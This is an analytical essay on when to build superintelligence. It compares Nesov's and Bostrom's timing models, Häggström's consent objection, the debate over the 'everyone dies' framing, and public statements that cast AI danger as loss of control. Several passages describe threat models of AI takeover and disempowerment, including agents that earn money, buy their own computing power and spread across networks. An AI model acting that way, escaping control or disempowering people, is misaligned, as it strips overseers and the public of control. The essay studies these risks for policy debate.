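Nesov thinks most arguments about how soon to build AGI use the wrong timescale. If building it now would leave humanity with a tiny share of the universe's resources, waiting perhaps 1,000 years could secure far more. If expansion into space takes a billion years or longer, 1,000 years is at most a millionth of that time, so on the total view the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about one in a million.

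One objection to a long pause in AI development is that something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Nesov replies that humanity itself would create almost all the dangers of the next 1,000 years, and that a world able to enforce such a long pause could probably prevent those too. He thinks the main remaining argument for speed is that AI could extend the lives of people alive now. He doubts that many people take this argument seriously, since so few sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope of later revival. This is weak evidence, because people may doubt that cryonics works. One commenter said that someone rebuilt from his frozen brain might be more like his twin than the same person.

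Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the interests of people alive now. He rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette and prefers that of risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

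(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting could make the launch safer, but people would die in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after it, and let the risk of catastrophe start at *p*₀ and fall at a rate *r*. Bostrom finds that the best time to wait is

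*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years, and the launch still has a 19% chance of killing everyone. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the model recommends launching at once, because so many people would die before the technology became much safer.

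The same reasoning can produce waits like Nesov's when applied to the whole future instead of the people alive now. In the last two rows of this table, *m*₀ is the share of the future's value that each year of waiting is expected to destroy, and *m*₁ is zero. Every row starts with a 50% risk.

| What counts, and what a year's wait costs | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year |
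|---|---|---|
| **People alive now:** 2.5% of them die | 9 years | None |
| **The whole future:** a 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 38 years | 170 years |
| **The whole future:** a billionth of the resources, with no other dangers | 170 years | 1,500 years |

Research is unlikely to reduce risk at a steady rate for 1,500 years. But the table shows that Nesov and Bostrom could agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast it is getting safer, and still recommend very different dates because they differ on whether people who don't exist yet count. Bostrom does not claim to have settled this. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyze timing from the wider perspective too, but left it for future work that might never get done.

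Bostrom's simplest model also does not count disempowerment as a harm in itself. It counts only extinction or, more generally, the expected share of people who die at launch. He says the highest tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be 100%, because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of people. If the survivors lived another 1,400 years, average remaining life, counting those killed, would be 700 years, compared with 40 now. But the survivors would live that long only if the AI gave them its medicine. If they had ordinary lifespans, the average would fall to 20 years, and the takeover would leave even people who cared only about their own survival worse off in expectation.

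Averaging life expectancy also leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept. By the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97% of people now if the other 3% could then live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations, most of people's actual preferences and any question of consent. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

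Bostrom explicitly limits his paper to existing people, so leaving out future generations narrows its scope but is not a mistake. The objection about consent is stronger, because it applies even if only existing people count. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A launch date that is best on average could therefore force many people to take a risk that is bad for them.

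Bostrom's practical suggestion is more cautious than his 97% figure. He recommends moving quickly until AGI is possible and then being ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, while researchers study the actual system. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, push research into the military or to less careful countries, or become permanent. Computing hardware might also keep improving during a pause, and AI could then advance explosively once the pause ended.

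*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026) adds that pausing development does not remove the danger from systems that already exist. An extra month of research is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk people face during that month. This gives a reason to pause while existing systems are still weak. Bostrom's argument favours pausing later, because researchers can learn more about a dangerous system once they have it.

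### The dispute over "everyone dies"

Someone who cares most about the cosmic endowment may find that warnings about death persuade more people. A commenter on Soares's post raised this concern, arguing that most people care much more about whether AI will kill them and their families than about who controls distant galaxies. If death is not almost certain, the commenter argued, telling people it is would be "deceptive rhetoric", like climate activists falsely saying that missing the latest emissions target would soon kill everyone. The commenter thought Soares should be especially careful to check the claim because it encouraged people to do what he already wanted.

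Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, and added a note at the start of his post saying it was only about AI systems with no concern for people. He saw no plausible future for humanity without something he would count as death. He did not think he had to mention in every warning that aliens might later bring people back, since people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers. He agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant only that people would be confined to the solar system, but he did not expect that outcome.

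This is a good defence against the charge of dishonesty, because Soares was saying what he believed. But he admitted that he had not studied the question in depth, and his audience may care much more about survival than he does, so they have a reason to want the question studied more carefully. Soares also doubted that most people mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones, and guessed that those who do would change their minds on reflection. Even if he is right, they are entitled to an accurate estimate of the danger to the people they care about now.

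Strong public warnings can also mislead people about what researchers think. One reader of the discussion had believed that practically everyone in the field thought unaligned AGI had a more than 90% chance of causing extinction, and was surprised to learn from the comments that this was wrong.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't express complete certainty. They consider it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone, and think most of the unlikely scenarios in which people survive would still be catastrophic. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend's life but leave them paralysed from the neck down, and that possibility is no reason to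 drink the poison.

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison to poison is fair if survival is as unlikely as they think. On Greenblatt's estimate, AI would be more like a poison that kills about half the people who drink it and leaves the rest in someone else's power. Drinking it would still be foolish, so Yudkowsky and Soares's advice doesn't depend on their prediction about deaths. But people who heard only "everyone dies" would misunderstand what might happen to them.

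### What public documents name as the danger

Public statements now often describe the danger as a loss of control. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized the 2023 statement on extinction, which put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 superintelligence statement as building on earlier letters of this kind. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* lists the dangers the 2025 statement raised.

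| Document | Danger it names | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement on AI risk, 2023** | Extinction | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
| **Superintelligence statement, October 2025** | Economic displacement, disempowerment, loss of freedom and extinction | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
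| **International AI Safety Report 2026** | Among other risks, AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be very hard or impossible | Nothing, since it reviews evidence for governments |
| ***Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026** | AI capabilities growing faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems | US support for international work on tools to slow automated AI development deliberately |

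These documents also had different signatories. More than 50,000 people, including religious leaders and politicians from left and right, signed the 2025 statement. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reports that celebrities and AI scientists also signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* came from inside the industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed it, and Willison names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among them.

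The change in wording does not show that people have stopped worrying about extinction. People who expect everyone to die and people who expect survivors can both support a warning about loss of control. The AI Impacts survey question similarly covers both outcomes. Readers may also take such a warning to be about death. TheZvi reprints and endorses the July letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and says it increased his hope "that we will manage to not die".

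Newer warnings also focus on control. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted a warning that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible". It described AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, all of which could happen without killing anyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* described an open letter that called for pro-human values and control over AI development.

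US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is worried about which country leads in AI, rather than whether humans remain in charge. Axios quotes him as saying that the United States can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Krueger says much the same about extinction.

A deliberate slowdown or a ban could reduce the risks of both extinction and takeover, so people can support these policies without agreeing about which outcome is worse. But the 2025 statement's conditions for lifting its ban would not fully protect human influence. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe and controllable, and the public supported building it, people might still gradually lose power to systems that obeyed their owners.
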